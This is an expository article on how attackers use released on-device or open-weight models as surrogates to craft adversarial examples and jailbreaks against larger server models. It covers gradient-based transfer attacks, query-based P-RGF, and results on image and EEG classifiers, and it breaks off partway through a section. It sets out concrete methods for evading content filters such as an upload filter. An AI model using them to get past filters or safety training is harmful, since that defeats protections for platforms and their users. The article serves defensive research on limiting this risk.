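# Attacks on large server models that start from released smaller models, and how to reduce them

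## Released models, server models and the security question

Companies that build machine-learning models often keep a large model on their servers and release a smaller one that does much the same work on a phone or laptop. Outsiders can only send inputs to the server model and see its outputs, but they can inspect the released model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine what it computes), because these are stored on hardware they own. The two models often share training data, a design or even most of their weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. An attacker can look for inputs that the released model gets wrong and then try them on the server model.

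Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, illustrate the problem with an image filter. A company trains a classifier to detect pornographic pictures and runs it on its servers, perhaps for several services; a company like Google, they suggest, could use one such model to screen both uploads to Google Drive and videos on YouTube. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past the filter can't inspect the model, so they upload a version, see whether it goes through, change it and try again. Finding one picture that works typically takes thousands of attempts, and the company can make each attempt harder by limiting the rate of uploads, requiring accounts or banning suspicious users. Then the company puts a small version of the filter on phones, to save bandwidth and keep users' photos private. The attacker buys a phone,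 extracts the model (how hard that is depends on how the developer protects it) and tests pictures against it for as long as they like, without the company seeing the attempts.

On the phone the attacker has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's weights. Against the server they have black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. The difference matters because of how people make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Given an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a nearby image x′ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

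maximise L(f(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, L is its loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse) and ε limits the size of the change so that a person looking at the picture won't notice it. Hong and colleagues allowed each colour value to move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which small change to each pixel raises the loss fastest. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate this from the server's answers, which takes thousands of queries.

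Attackers can skip much of this work because an adversarial example made on one model often fools another, even though nobody adjusted it for the second model. This is called transfer, and the model on which the attacker prepares the example is called a surrogate. Attackers have always been able to train their own surrogates, but in the phone case the defender gives them one, and it is likely to be better than one they could have built.

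For language models, the corresponding attack is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The analogy is loose because a jailbreak can be any text, whereas an adversarial image has to stay close to the original. Judging whether a jailbreak worked also requires deciding whether the answer is harmful. Hong and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They expected the scenario to extend easily to tasks such as text classification, but a chatbot that writes free text differs more from an image classifier than a spam detector does, so their results may not hold for chatbots.

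### How developers make small models

How much a released model reveals about the server model depends on what the two have in common, which depends on how the developer made the released model. Hong and colleagues compared the main methods, usually with a ResNet50, a standard image-classification network, as the server model.

Quantization stores the same network with less precise numbers. In their version, 8-bit integers replace the usual 32-bit floating-point values for both the weights and the intermediate results, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size and lets cheap hardware run it quickly. The developer does no further training. The quantized model keeps the server model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and, apart from rounding, its weights.

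Pruning deletes connections in a model. The developer sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, assuming they contribute least, and continues until accuracy drops. Hong and colleagues raised the share of deleted weights in steps of 5 percentage points and stopped once accuracy had fallen by more than 4%, when about half the weights were zero. Pruning doesn't change the architecture or the remaining weights.

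Distillation trains a new, smaller network to reproduce the outputs of the large one. The large model, or teacher, gives each image a score for every possible label. A picture of a cat might score high for cat, low for lynx and close to zero for lorry. The small model, or student, learns to match these scores along with the correct labels. The two models share no weights and may have quite different architectures, but the student learns to score images as the teacher does, including some of its errors. Hong and colleagues suspect that a distilled model is useful to an attacker because it has been trained to agree with the teacher in this way.

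A developer can also start from an architecture that is small by design. Engineers designed some of these by hand, including MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet. Others, such as NASNet, came from neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs and keeps the good ones. Hong and colleagues trained these networks from scratch on the server model's training data, so each network shares only its data and task with the server model.

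In the "once-for-all" approach, the developer trains one big network so that smaller networks cut out of it already work, then picks one to suit each device without further training. In the network that Hong and colleagues used, the smaller networks vary in the number of layers per block, the width of those layers and the size of the image patch that each filter covers. Accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, ranged from 78.2% for the full network to 70.6% for the smallest. Each smaller network takes its weights from the full one, so the two are nearly as similar as a model and its pruned copy.

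The methods that cost the developer least leave the released and server models with the most in common, and in Hong and colleagues' measurements they also helped the attacker most.

### Released and served models in 2026

Large language models now come in such pairs too, though developers differ in how much they disclose about the relation.

Meta has been the most specific. Its Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters, or weights, and runs on a single consumer graphics card. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, describes it as "distilled from Muse Spark", a much larger model, and as generally less capable. In a passage that IT-Online reproduces, Meta adds that it trained Glimmer on Spark's outputs by logit distillation, with a data mix similar to Spark's. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to each candidate for the next word before it turns them into probabilities,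 so Glimmer had far more to imitate than finished text. Meta also used distillation late in training, alongside reinforcement learning, according to Business Standard's *Muse Glimmer 30B*. It then quantized the result to about 4 bits per weight for people with smaller machines. Quantization keeps the compressed Glimmer close to the full version but doesn't bring either closer to Spark.

Until October 2026, this was one of the industry's clearest cases of a released model beside a served one. Then Meta published weights for Spark as well. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model of 816 billion parameters, with safety training added because the weights would be public. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) gives the version. An attacker interested in Muse Spark no longer has to start from its student,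 because the weights of a close relative of the served model are public. The news site Arab48 reported in *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) that Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models remain available only through its own services.

Google says less about Gemma, its family of open models, and Gemini, the family it serves. It launched Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, the date of 9to5Google's *Google announces open Gemma 4 model with Apache 2.0 license* (2026), in four sizes, two of them meant for phones and other small devices. In its launch post, *Gemma 4*, Google says it built the models from the same "research and technology as Gemini 3", and Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page has a similar phrase. This could mean shared training data, a shared architecture, distillation or only shared know-how, which are very different things for an attacker. Gemma 4 is still current. MedGemma 2,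 a medical model that Google made generally available on 4 December 2026, is based on it, according to Mint's *Google introduces MedGemma 2* (2026).

OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, while it continued to serve its GPT models. In the introduction to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI warns that a determined attacker could fine-tune the released weights (train them further) to remove the refusals, and that it could not then add protections or withdraw access, as it can with a served model. The introduction does not describe any weights, data or outputs that the open and served models share. Its warning concerns misuse of the released model itself. Harm to the server model is a separate risk, because a released model too weak to be dangerous could still be a good surrogate for a stronger one.

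### Two games

Measuring how much a release harms the server model requires a comparison with the case where the developer releases nothing. Hong and colleagues set up this comparison as two games between the developer, as defender, and an attacker.

In Game A, the defender trains a server model by some procedure T₁, making it as large and accurate as they wish, and gives the attacker query access. The attacker tries to turn an ordinary input from the data into an adversarial example, and wins if the server model misclassifies the result. The fewer queries the attacker sends to the server, the more efficient the attack.

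In Game B the defender trains the server model with the same procedure T₁, makes a small model with a second procedure T₂, and gives the attacker the small model outright. The winning condition is the same as before, so fooling the small model does not count as a win. Only queries to the server are counted, so the attacker can experiment freely on the small model.

The vulnerability increase is the difference between the two chances of success:

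vulnerability increase = Pr[attacker wins Game B] − Pr[attacker wins Game A]

If an attacker succeeds on 30% of images without the released model and on 80% with it, the release has raised the vulnerability by 50 percentage points. Hong and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about this measure. They introduce it as a difference in queries, but their formula uses success rates, and they then use the number of queries as an additional measure when the success rates are similar. The second measure is needed because an attacker with no limit on queries might win both games nearly every time. The formula would then give an increase of about zero, even if the released model had cut the work from thousands of queries to a dozen. That reduction would matter a great deal to a company that bans users after a hundred failed uploads. Any figure for the vulnerability increase therefore applies only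 to a particular limit on queries.

The formula also gives zero when the server model is already trivial to evade. Hong and colleagues accept this result because releasing a small model then does no further damage.

Framing the problem as a difference makes the defender's task much easier. Nobody has found an efficient way to make a large classifier resist adversarial examples in general. According to Hong and colleagues in 2022, the best methods considerably reduced accuracy, multiplied the computation by 100 to 1,000, or did not scale to the strongest models. In their games, the server model may stay as fragile as it was, provided that the release makes it no easier to fool. The defender can work towards this by changing T₂ alone.

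They hold T₁ fixed because a company would not accept a worse flagship product in order to ship a small model. The procedure behind a large server model is likely to be complicated, and its whole purpose is to produce the best model possible. This assumption about priorities suits the common case in which the small model is an afterthought, but a developer who runs a safety filter might reasonably choose otherwise.

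### The trivial solution

The defender could train the released model on different data, with a different architecture, settings and training procedure, so that it shares only the task with the server model. Hong and colleagues argue that the vulnerability increase is then zero by definition, because the attacker could have trained such a model without help.

That argument depends on which models the attacker in Game A can train. A student with one graphics card can train an image classifier on a public dataset, so the argument holds for the models in their experiments. Few attackers could train a language model of 30 billion parameters, but attackers can download one that another company has released, so a new open language model should probably be compared with the best surrogate already available. OpenAI reasoned similarly about a different risk when it asked whether gpt-oss-120b would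 significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It concluded that the model would not, because on most of its tests one or more existing open models came close to matching even a version that OpenAI had deliberately fine-tuned for harm.

Hong and colleagues call the separate pipeline "trivial and uninteresting", mainly because of the labour it requires. The developer has to collect two datasets, maintain two training systems and fix the bugs in both, which adds expense to a small model that was supposed to be inexpensive.

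They also expect a loss of accuracy, since a small model trained from scratch often does worse than one derived from a large model. Their ImageNet results support this. The server model's accuracy was 75.3%, the quantized copy matched it, and the pruned copy reached 73.0%, while the compact networks trained from scratch reached 71.1% (NASNet), 70.8% (MobileNetV2) and 50.2% (SqueezeNet). Part of that gap must come from size, because the compact networks are much smaller than a quantized ResNet50. The pattern does not hold on CIFAR10, an easier benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories. MobileNetV2 trained from scratch scored 91.6% against the server model's 91.0%, and NASNet did slightly better from scratch (84.7%) than by distillation (81.8%). All these networks were trained on the server model's training data, which a fully separate pipeline would not have.

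A developer could avoid the accuracy penalty by building a second large model, independent of the first, and compressing that one for release, but it would then pay twice for the most expensive part of the work.

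## How a released model helps an attacker reach the server model

An attacker who holds the released model can use it in two ways. In a transfer attack, they prepare an adversarial example entirely on the released model and send the picture to the server once. In a query attack, they refine the picture using the server's answers, and the released model helps them decide which changes to try.

Both attacks rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a picture, this is a list with one number for each colour value, showing how fast the loss rises as that value increases. A 32×32 colour picture has 3,072 colour values, three per pixel. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the whole list at once by backpropagation, the method developers use to train the model.

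### Preparing the example on the released model

The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. If gᵣ is the gradient of the released model's loss at the picture x, the attacker computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(gᵣ)

The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, so every colour value moves up or down by the full ε, however steep its slope. If the loss were a linear function of the picture, no other change within the limit would raise it more. With the limit of 8/255 that Hong and colleagues used, a colour value of 100 becomes 92 or 108.

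Such small changes can fool a model because there are many of them and they all push the loss up. If the loss changed linearly with the input and the slopes had an average size of m, it would rise by ε × 3,072 × m, or about 96m. Random changes of 8 steps up or down would mostly cancel out. If all the slopes were the same size, the combined effect of these random changes would typically be about 55 times smaller (the square root of 3,072).

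Real networks are not straight-line functions, so the slopes change as the picture does. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking several smaller steps and recalculating the gradient before each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents it as the more powerful, multi-step version of FGSM:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + η · sign(gᵣ(xₜ))]

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, gᵣ(xₜ) is the released model's gradient at that picture and η is the step size. The projection Π moves any colour value outside the allowed range back to its nearest edge. Hong and colleagues fixed the step at 2/255 and called their version PGD-10, after its ten steps. A value that starts at 100 can reach 108 in four steps but can't go higher. In the remaining steps, it can move back if its slope changes sign.

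Examples that a model gets wrong with high confidence are more likely to transfer than those that barely cross its decision boundary, according to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018). The attacker therefore keeps altering an example after the released model first gets it wrong, using the whole allowance to make that model's loss as large as possible.

### Why the example also fools the server model

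Let Lₛ be the server model's loss and gₛ its gradient at x. For a small change δ to the picture,

Lₛ(x + δ) ≈ Lₛ(x) + ⟨δ, gₛ⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product: multiply each number in one list by the matching number in the other, then add up the results. For an FGSM step made on the released model, δ is ε · sign(gᵣ), so

rise in the server's loss ≈ ε · ⟨sign(gᵣ), gₛ⟩

Each colour value adds to the rise if the two gradients have the same sign there and subtracts from it if their signs differ. The largest possible rise is ε times the sum of the absolute values in gₛ, which an attacker could achieve only with the server's own gradient.

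The signs don't have to agree very often. Suppose that all the server's slopes have the same size m and that the signs match for 60% of the 3,072 colour values. The rise is then 60% minus 40%, or a fifth, of the maximum, which is about 19m. That is about eleven times the typical effect of random changes of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general condition that the inner product has to be positive and ε large enough.

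The relation is even simpler if the limit applies to the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of its squares) and not to each colour value. Demontis and colleagues showed that the rise from a transferred example, divided by the rise from an example made on the server model itself, is then

cos(gᵣ, gₛ) = ⟨gᵣ, gₛ⟩ / (‖gᵣ‖ · ‖gₛ‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. This cosine is the input-gradient similarity. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The fraction is slightly different under a per-value limit, but it still depends on how well the gradients align. Demontis and colleagues compared many types of classifier on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, and found that attacks transferred better from surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's. A quantized copy differs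 from the server model only by rounding, so its cosine should be close to 1.

Models that share no weights can also have aligned gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they made adversarial examples on a deep network and ran a linear classifier on them. When both models were wrong, their labels matched 84.6% of the time. A third type of model, built to respond only near particular points, matched the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all shared mistakes.

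The size of gₛ also matters, because an example from any reasonably aligned surrogate does more damage when the server's loss rises steeply. Demontis and colleagues found that models with stronger regularization (a training penalty on complexity) had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. A developer who is unwilling to change the server model can influence only the alignment.

A serious objection to the straight-line approximation is that many networks are made up of a huge number of small regions, each with a different linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from a picture to its FGSM example crosses many of these regions, more than a path in a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. The finding rules out the literal claim that the network is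 linear around each picture, but slopes may still change little from one region to the next, and counting regions doesn't measure that change. The inner product is therefore better for comparing how useful two surrogates will be than for predicting the server's loss.

The transfer attack also gives the attacker no chance to correct it. If the two gradients point in opposing directions for a particular picture, the change makes the server model more confident of the right answer.

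### Estimating the server's gradient from queries

An attacker who can send queries doesn't have to trust the released model. If the server returns its confidence scores, the attacker can calculate the loss from each answer and measure how it responds to a small change. For a direction u (a pattern of changes, scaled to length 1) and a small number σ,

slope along u = [Lₛ(x + σu) − Lₛ(x)] / σ ≈ ⟨u, gₛ⟩

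This requires the server to return scores. An upload filter that only accepts or rejects a picture reveals much less, and attacks that rely on such decisions often need many more queries. Hong and colleagues tested their defence against a score-based attack to give the attacker every advantage.

The obvious way to estimate a gradient from queries is to nudge each colour value up and then down. For a 32×32 picture, one estimate takes 6,144 queries, and the attacker needs a new estimate after each step. Hong and colleagues allowed their attacker 4,000 queries per picture in total.

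Random gradient-free estimation (RGF) uses far fewer. The attacker draws q random directions u₁ to u_q, measures the slope along each and takes a weighted average:

ĝ = (1/q) · Σ (slope along uᵢ) · uᵢ

The estimate ĝ weights each direction by the slope of the loss along it, so a direction along which the loss falls is reversed. The attacker uses ĝ in place of the gradient in PGD, takes a step and repeats the process. A batch of ten or fifty directions gives only a rough estimate, but with exact slopes the inner product of ĝ and gₛ is never negative, because each direction contributes the square of its own slope. Unless all the slopes are zero, a small enough step along ĝ therefore raises the server's loss, which is not guaranteed for a step along the released model's gradient.

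### What the released model's gradient is worth

In a picture with thousands of colour values, nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, measure the quality of an estimate by its squared cosine with the true gradient, which is also the share of the squared gradient that the estimate captures. They show that the loss reduction they can guarantee from a step is proportional to this share. (An attacker wants the loss to rise, but the calculation is the same with the sign reversed.)

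In d dimensions, the squared cosines between the gradient and any d perpendicular directions add up to 1. If the directions are random, each squared cosine averages 1/d by symmetry, so the sum for q perpendicular directions averages q/d. For a 32×32 colour picture, d is 3,072, so the sum for fifty directions averages about 1.6%.

Suppose the released model's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the server model's gradient. Its direction then captures 0.4², or 0.16, of the squared length of the server's gradient. The attacker would need about 490 random directions to capture as much, because the gradient has 3,072 dimensions and 0.16 × 3,072 ≈ 490. The attacker can get the direction from the released model without querying the server, but needs one query to measure the slope along it.

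The value of this transfer prior grows with the square of the cosine and in proportion to the size of the picture. The table applies the same calculation to other cosines and to the 224×224 ImageNet pictures that Hong and colleagues used.

| Cosine with the server's gradient | Share of squared gradient captured | Equivalent random directions, 32×32 picture | Equivalent random directions, 224×224 picture |
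|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 8 | 380 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 31 | 1,500 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 120 | 6,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 490 | 24,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 2,000 | 96,000 |

Halving the cosine reduces the prior's value to a quarter, so a defender can gain substantial protection without making the two models completely different.

The attacker can also combine the prior with random directions. If c is the prior's cosine, Cheng, Wu and Zhu show that the prior and q random directions perpendicular to it capture on average

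c² + (1 − c²) · q/(d − 1)

With a cosine of 0.4 and 50 random directions, the attacker captures 17.4% of the squared gradient using 51 slope measurements, compared with 1.7% if all 51 directions are random. A bad prior does little harm under this formula. If c is 0, the attacker wastes one query and still captures slightly more than q/d from the random directions.

These figures are idealised because they assume exact slopes and a search over every possible pattern of changes. A server might round its scores or add noise to them, and real attackers often search a smaller set of patterns. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) limited the random patterns in one version of their attack to a resolution of 50×50, which reduced the search from about 270,000 dimensions to 7,500. If such coarse patterns contained half of the squared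 gradient, about 2,400 random directions within them would match a prior with a cosine of 0.4, compared with about 43,000 in the full space. The prior would still be useful, but the idealised calculation would overstate its benefit by a factor of 18.

### How P-RGF uses the prior

The method that Cheng, Dong and colleagues proposed in 2019, prior-guided random gradient-free estimation (P-RGF), uses the surrogate's gradient to bias the random search. Their surrogate was a publicly known network; in the scenario here, it is the released model. The attacker scales the released model's gradient to length 1, which gives a direction v, and draws each trial direction as

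uᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · wᵢ

where wᵢ is a random direction perpendicular to v. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how closely the trial directions follow the released model. At 0 they avoid its gradient altogether, and at 1 they all coincide with it. The attacker then measures slopes and averages the directions as in ordinary RGF.

To choose λ, the attacker needs the cosine c between v and the server's gradient. This cosine is the slope along v divided by the gradient's length. The attacker can find the slope with a small test change along v, and can estimate the length by measuring slopes along a few random directions. The squared slope along a random direction is on average 1/d of the gradient's squared length, so the mean squared slope multiplied by d approximates the squared length. Cheng and colleagues used ten directions and repeated the measurement only every ten steps, because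 the length usually changes slowly.

They then derived the value of λ that gives the most accurate estimate for a given c, d and q:

λ = 0 if c² ≤ 1/(d + 2q − 2)

λ = 1 if c² ≥ (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2)

λ = (1 − c²)(c²(d + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2c²dq − c⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1) in between

The weight rises as the prior gets better. It falls as the attacker can make more queries per step, if the prior is better than a random direction.

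For a 32×32 picture and fifty queries per step, λ reaches 1 at a cosine of only about 0.18. The prior in the worked example has a cosine of 0.4, well above this threshold, so the attacker uses the released model's gradient unchanged and uses no queries on random directions in that step. With batches of ten queries, the size that Hong and colleagues used, the threshold falls to about 0.08. Random directions are so uninformative in high dimensions that mixing them with even a mediocre prior makes the estimate worse, unless the attacker samples many of them.

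Mixing does help when the prior is weaker. At a cosine of 0.1 and fifty queries, the formula sets λ to about 0.014. The resulting estimate captures 1.9% of the squared gradient, compared with 1.0% for the prior alone and 1.6% for ordinary RGF. The 2021 method, which measures the slope along v separately and adds perpendicular random directions, would capture about 2.6% with one more slope measurement. P-RGF is less efficient here because its trial directions all have a component along v, so the attacker keeps remeasuring part of the same slope.

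In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on the Inception-v3 network, the surrogate's gradient was most useful at the start of an attack. Its cosine similarity to the target's gradient fell as the picture changed, and so did λ, the best weight to give the surrogate's gradient. An attacker who recalculates this weight during the attack can rely on the surrogate early and on queries later. Against another network, ResNet-50, this reduced the average number of queries in a successful attack from 673 to 265, even though the surrogate was a different network from the target.

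A prior that points the opposite way is as useful to this attacker as one that points the right way. The formulas for λ contain only c², so a cosine of −0.4 helps as much as 0.4. The attacker measures the slope along v and, if the slope is negative, replaces v with −v. In a single transfer attempt, the opposite gradient would lower the server's loss and the attack would fail, unless the attacker knew to reverse it. To deny a query attacker any help, a developer therefore has to bring the cosine close to zero, not far below it.

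## Measurements on image classifiers

Hong and colleagues tested both attacks on what they count as 19 pairs of server and released models, although their main results list 18 besides the baselines. The pairs cover all the compression methods described earlier, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each pair, they attacked 1,000 images and repeated the experiment five times. Query attackers used P-RGF and could send the server at most 4,000 queries per image.

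### Measuring success

For transfer attacks, they report the relative fooling rate (RFR), which compares the damage done by transferred examples with the damage done by examples made on the server model itself:

RFR = (clean accuracy − accuracy on transferred examples) / (clean accuracy − accuracy on white-box examples)

Suppose the server model classifies 91% of ordinary images correctly. Examples made with its own weights reduce this to 1%, and examples made on the released model reduce it to 31%. The transferred examples lower accuracy by 60 points, compared with 90 for the examples made with the server model's weights, so the RFR is 60/90, or 0.67. At an RFR of 1, the attacker gains nothing more by stealing the server model's weights.

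RFR is a ratio, so it can be high even when the actual harm is small. If a white-box attack could only lower accuracy from 91% to 81%, an RFR of 1 would mean a loss of ten percentage points.

The reported results for query attacks are the fooling rate (FR), which is the share of images for which the attack succeeds within 4,000 queries, and the average number of queries.

### Results on CIFAR-10

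The server model here is a ResNet50. The last column is calculated from the two columns before it, as explained below, and does not appear in the paper.

| Model the attacker holds | RFR (PGD) | Average queries | FR | Queries per success (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,047 | 28% | about 600 |
| Quantized copy | 1.00 | 14 | 100% | 14 |
| Pruned copy | 1.00 | 15 | 100% | 15 |
| Distilled ResNet18 | 0.70 | 752 | 85% | about 180 |
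| NASNet trained from scratch | 0.46 | 1,486 | 67% | about 250 |
| Attacker's own new ResNet50 | 0.66 | 864 | 82% | about 175 |

Examples made on the quantized and pruned copies were as effective as white-box examples, which are made on the server model itself. With these copies, the query attack succeeded on every image after an average of 14 or 15 queries, little more than one batch of ten.

A surrogate can greatly help a query attacker even if adversarial examples made on it transfer badly. Examples made on NASNet did less than half the damage of white-box examples, but using NASNet as a surrogate raised the query attack's fooling rate from 28% to 67%, because the attacker can use queries to correct the surrogate's imprecise guidance.

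### The hundredfold increase

According to the abstract, a released model increases the server model's vulnerability by up to 100 times. The CIFAR-10 averages give a larger ratio of 218 (3,047 queries divided by 14), but they appear to count each failed attack as 4,000 queries. Without a released model, 72% of attacks fail, which would account for 2,880 of the 3,047 queries (0.72 × 4,000). The other rows with failures fit this reading, since the average in each exceeds the failures' contribution by roughly 150 queries, which would be an odd coincidence if the averages left the failures out.

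The average therefore reflects both how often the attack works and how many queries it takes. Subtracting the queries used on failures from the first row's average leaves 167 per image, or about 600 per success. The published fooling rates are rounded, so the estimate of 600 could be off by about 70 either way. By this estimate, a success takes 43 times as many queries without the quantized copy as with it.

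That figure probably understates the benefit, because the 28% of images that an unaided attacker can alter successfully are probably the easiest, while the average of 14 queries covers every image. On the remaining 72%, the unaided attacker uses 4,000 queries and fails. With the quantized copy, those images take at most about 19 queries each on average, a reduction of more than 200-fold with no known upper limit.

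The ratio also depends on the query limit the experimenters set. If they had allowed 10,000 queries and fooled no more images, the unaided attack's average would have risen to about 7,400 queries and the ratio from 218 to more than 500, with the same two attacks. "Up to 100 times" is a fair order-of-magnitude estimate of the reduction in queries. The rise in the fooling rate from 28% to 100% is easier to interpret for a company deciding whether to release a quantized filter.

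### What the attacker could have done anyway

These comparisons assume that the attacker would otherwise have no surrogate. The last row of the table is for an attacker who has trained a new ResNet50 and already succeeds on 82% of images.

Against that baseline, the quantized copy raises the fooling rate by 18 points instead of 72. It still cuts the average number of queries from 864 to 14, or from about 175 to 14 counting only successful attacks. The distilled ResNet18 raises the fooling rate by only 3 points. With 1,000 images per test, the standard error on the difference between two such rates is about 1.7 points (less if both tests used the same images), so this gain is barely distinguishable from chance. NASNet does 15 points worse than the attacker's own model, so a well-prepared attacker would ignore it.

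Training such a good surrogate is easy only with a standard network and a public benchmark. A company's pornography filter may have been trained on millions of images that nobody else has labelled, and an attacker's own substitute would probably be much worse. For such a company, these figures put the harm from releasing a distilled model between 3 and 57 points, depending on how well the attacker could do without it.

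### Pruning on ImageNet

The ImageNet results contain a discrepancy. In the main results, the pruned ResNet50 has an RFR of 0.77, and the query attack fools it on 88% of images after an average of 601 queries. A later table in the same paper gives an RFR of 1.00, a fooling rate of 100% and an average of 12 queries. The two sets of figures can't both describe the same model under the same attack. Pruning offers some protection on ImageNet if the first set is right, but none if the second is.

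Evidence from EEG, which records electrical signals from the scalp, suggests that pruning does weaken transfer, but only slightly. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) studied networks that use these signals to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. They compressed two networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, for nine people, and trained each version three times. Their measure of transfer, called transfer efficiency, has the same formula as RFR.

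Adversarial examples made on 8-bit copies transferred to the originals almost perfectly, with an RFR of 0.997 for EEGNet and 0.996 for ShallowConvNet. For copies with half the weights removed, the figures were 0.928 and 0.904. Transfer from these pruned copies was imperfect for all nine people on both networks, but the gap was small. A direct attack cut EEGNet's accuracy from 57.4% to 22.8%, so an RFR of 0.928 means that attacks from the pruned copy would leave it at about 25.3%, which is 2.5 points higher than under the direct attack.

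Rehman and Shafique also observed that transfer efficiency approaches 1 as the attack gets stronger, because direct and transferred attacks both reduce accuracy to its minimum. Changes of 8/255 are enough to destroy the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The RFR of 1.00 that Hong and colleagues found for their pruned CIFAR-10 model could therefore hide a difference of this size.

Removing still more of the network does not solve the problem, because it makes the network too inaccurate to use. When Rehman and Shafique removed 70% of EEGNet's weights, its accuracy on unaltered signals fell to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four movements.

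### What predicts the risk

Hong and colleagues looked for a measurement that developers could use to predict how much a released model would help an attacker. They gave the released model and the server model the same images and calculated the cosine similarity of their outputs, activations (the intermediate values inside the network) and input gradients. Overall, the release helped the attacker more when the two models were more alike. Similarity of input gradients was the best predictor, while similarity of activations failed to predict how much the release helped.

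Comparing activations directly fails because the same computation can be laid out inside a network in many ways. For example, a layer with two units might produce the values (1, 0) for some image. Swapping the units, along with their connections to the next layer, changes these values to (0, 1). The network still gives the same answer to every image and is fooled by the same examples, but the cosine between the two sets of activations is 0. Nothing in separate training makes two networks put the same feature in the same unit, and if their layers differ in size, there is no obvious way to pair the units.

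Outputs don't have this problem, because the third score means "bird" in both models. But two accurate models will both give a clear, unaltered photograph of a bird a high score for "bird", so their outputs will be nearly identical even if quite different changes to the image would fool them.

The input gradient describes how a model responds to small changes in its input, and both models' gradients are taken with respect to the same pixels. As shown earlier, how closely these gradients align also determines how much a transferred example raises the server model's loss.

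Rehman and Shafique's measurements fit this explanation closely. They calculated the cosine between the two models' gradients on examples that both models classified correctly, and counted how often the gradients had the same sign.

| Compressed copy | Input-gradient cosine | Matching signs | RFR on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, 8-bit | 0.998 | 98.6% | 0.997 |
| EEGNet, half the weights removed | 0.921 | 86.1% | 0.928 |
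| ShallowConvNet, 8-bit | 0.996 | 97.8% | 0.996 |
| ShallowConvNet, half the weights removed | 0.901 | 84.8% | 0.904 |

The cosine and the RFR differ by less than 0.01 in every row. This agreement must be partly luck, since the formula that equates them holds for a single small step under a limit on the overall size of the change, whereas these attacks took 20 steps under a limit on the change to each value. If all slopes were equally steep, 86.1% matching signs would produce only 72% of the maximum rise in loss, which is worse transfer than was measured. Presumably the signs differ mostly where the slopes are close to zero and have little effect on the loss.

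The cosine distinguishes compression methods better than individual models. Among copies made by the same method, Rehman and Shafique did not consistently find better transfer at higher cosines, and they do not claim that the cosine causes the difference in transfer. A developer could use it to choose between pruning and quantization, but it may not reliably rank ten pruned models.

### Shared weights, architecture and further training

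The CIFAR-10 table also gives a rough idea of how much it helps the attacker to share the server model's architecture and weights. NASNet and the attacker's own ResNet50 were both trained from scratch. The ResNet50, which has the server model's architecture, had an RFR of 0.66, against 0.46 for NASNet. Sharing the architecture therefore raised the RFR by about 0.2, though some of this difference may be due to NASNet's lower accuracy. The quantized copy, which also has the server model's weights, had an RFR of 1.00, so sharing the weights added roughly another 0.34.

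The distilled ResNet18 reached 0.70 with a smaller network and none of the server model's weights. Training it to imitate the server model's outputs seems to have made up for the difference in architecture, but the table has no ResNet18 trained without distillation to confirm this.

Training a copy for accuracy alone does not reward a change in its gradients, and Rehman and Shafique's results give little evidence that longer training makes a copy drift away from the original. One of their 8-bit versions went through quantization-aware training, which continues training the network while simulating the rounding. Its gradients were as close to the original's as those of the version without extra training (a cosine of 0.998 for both), and its examples transferred equally well. They also retrained the pruned copies to recover lost accuracy, and those still reached an RFR above 0.9.

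### Why some studies found poor transfer from quantized models

Earlier research seems to contradict the finding that quantized copies make near-perfect surrogates. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) reports very poor transfer between full-precision and quantized models, and suggests that rounding leaves their gradients misaligned. *TREND* (2020) tested ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10 and found very low transfer when the input image itself was reduced to one or two bits per value.

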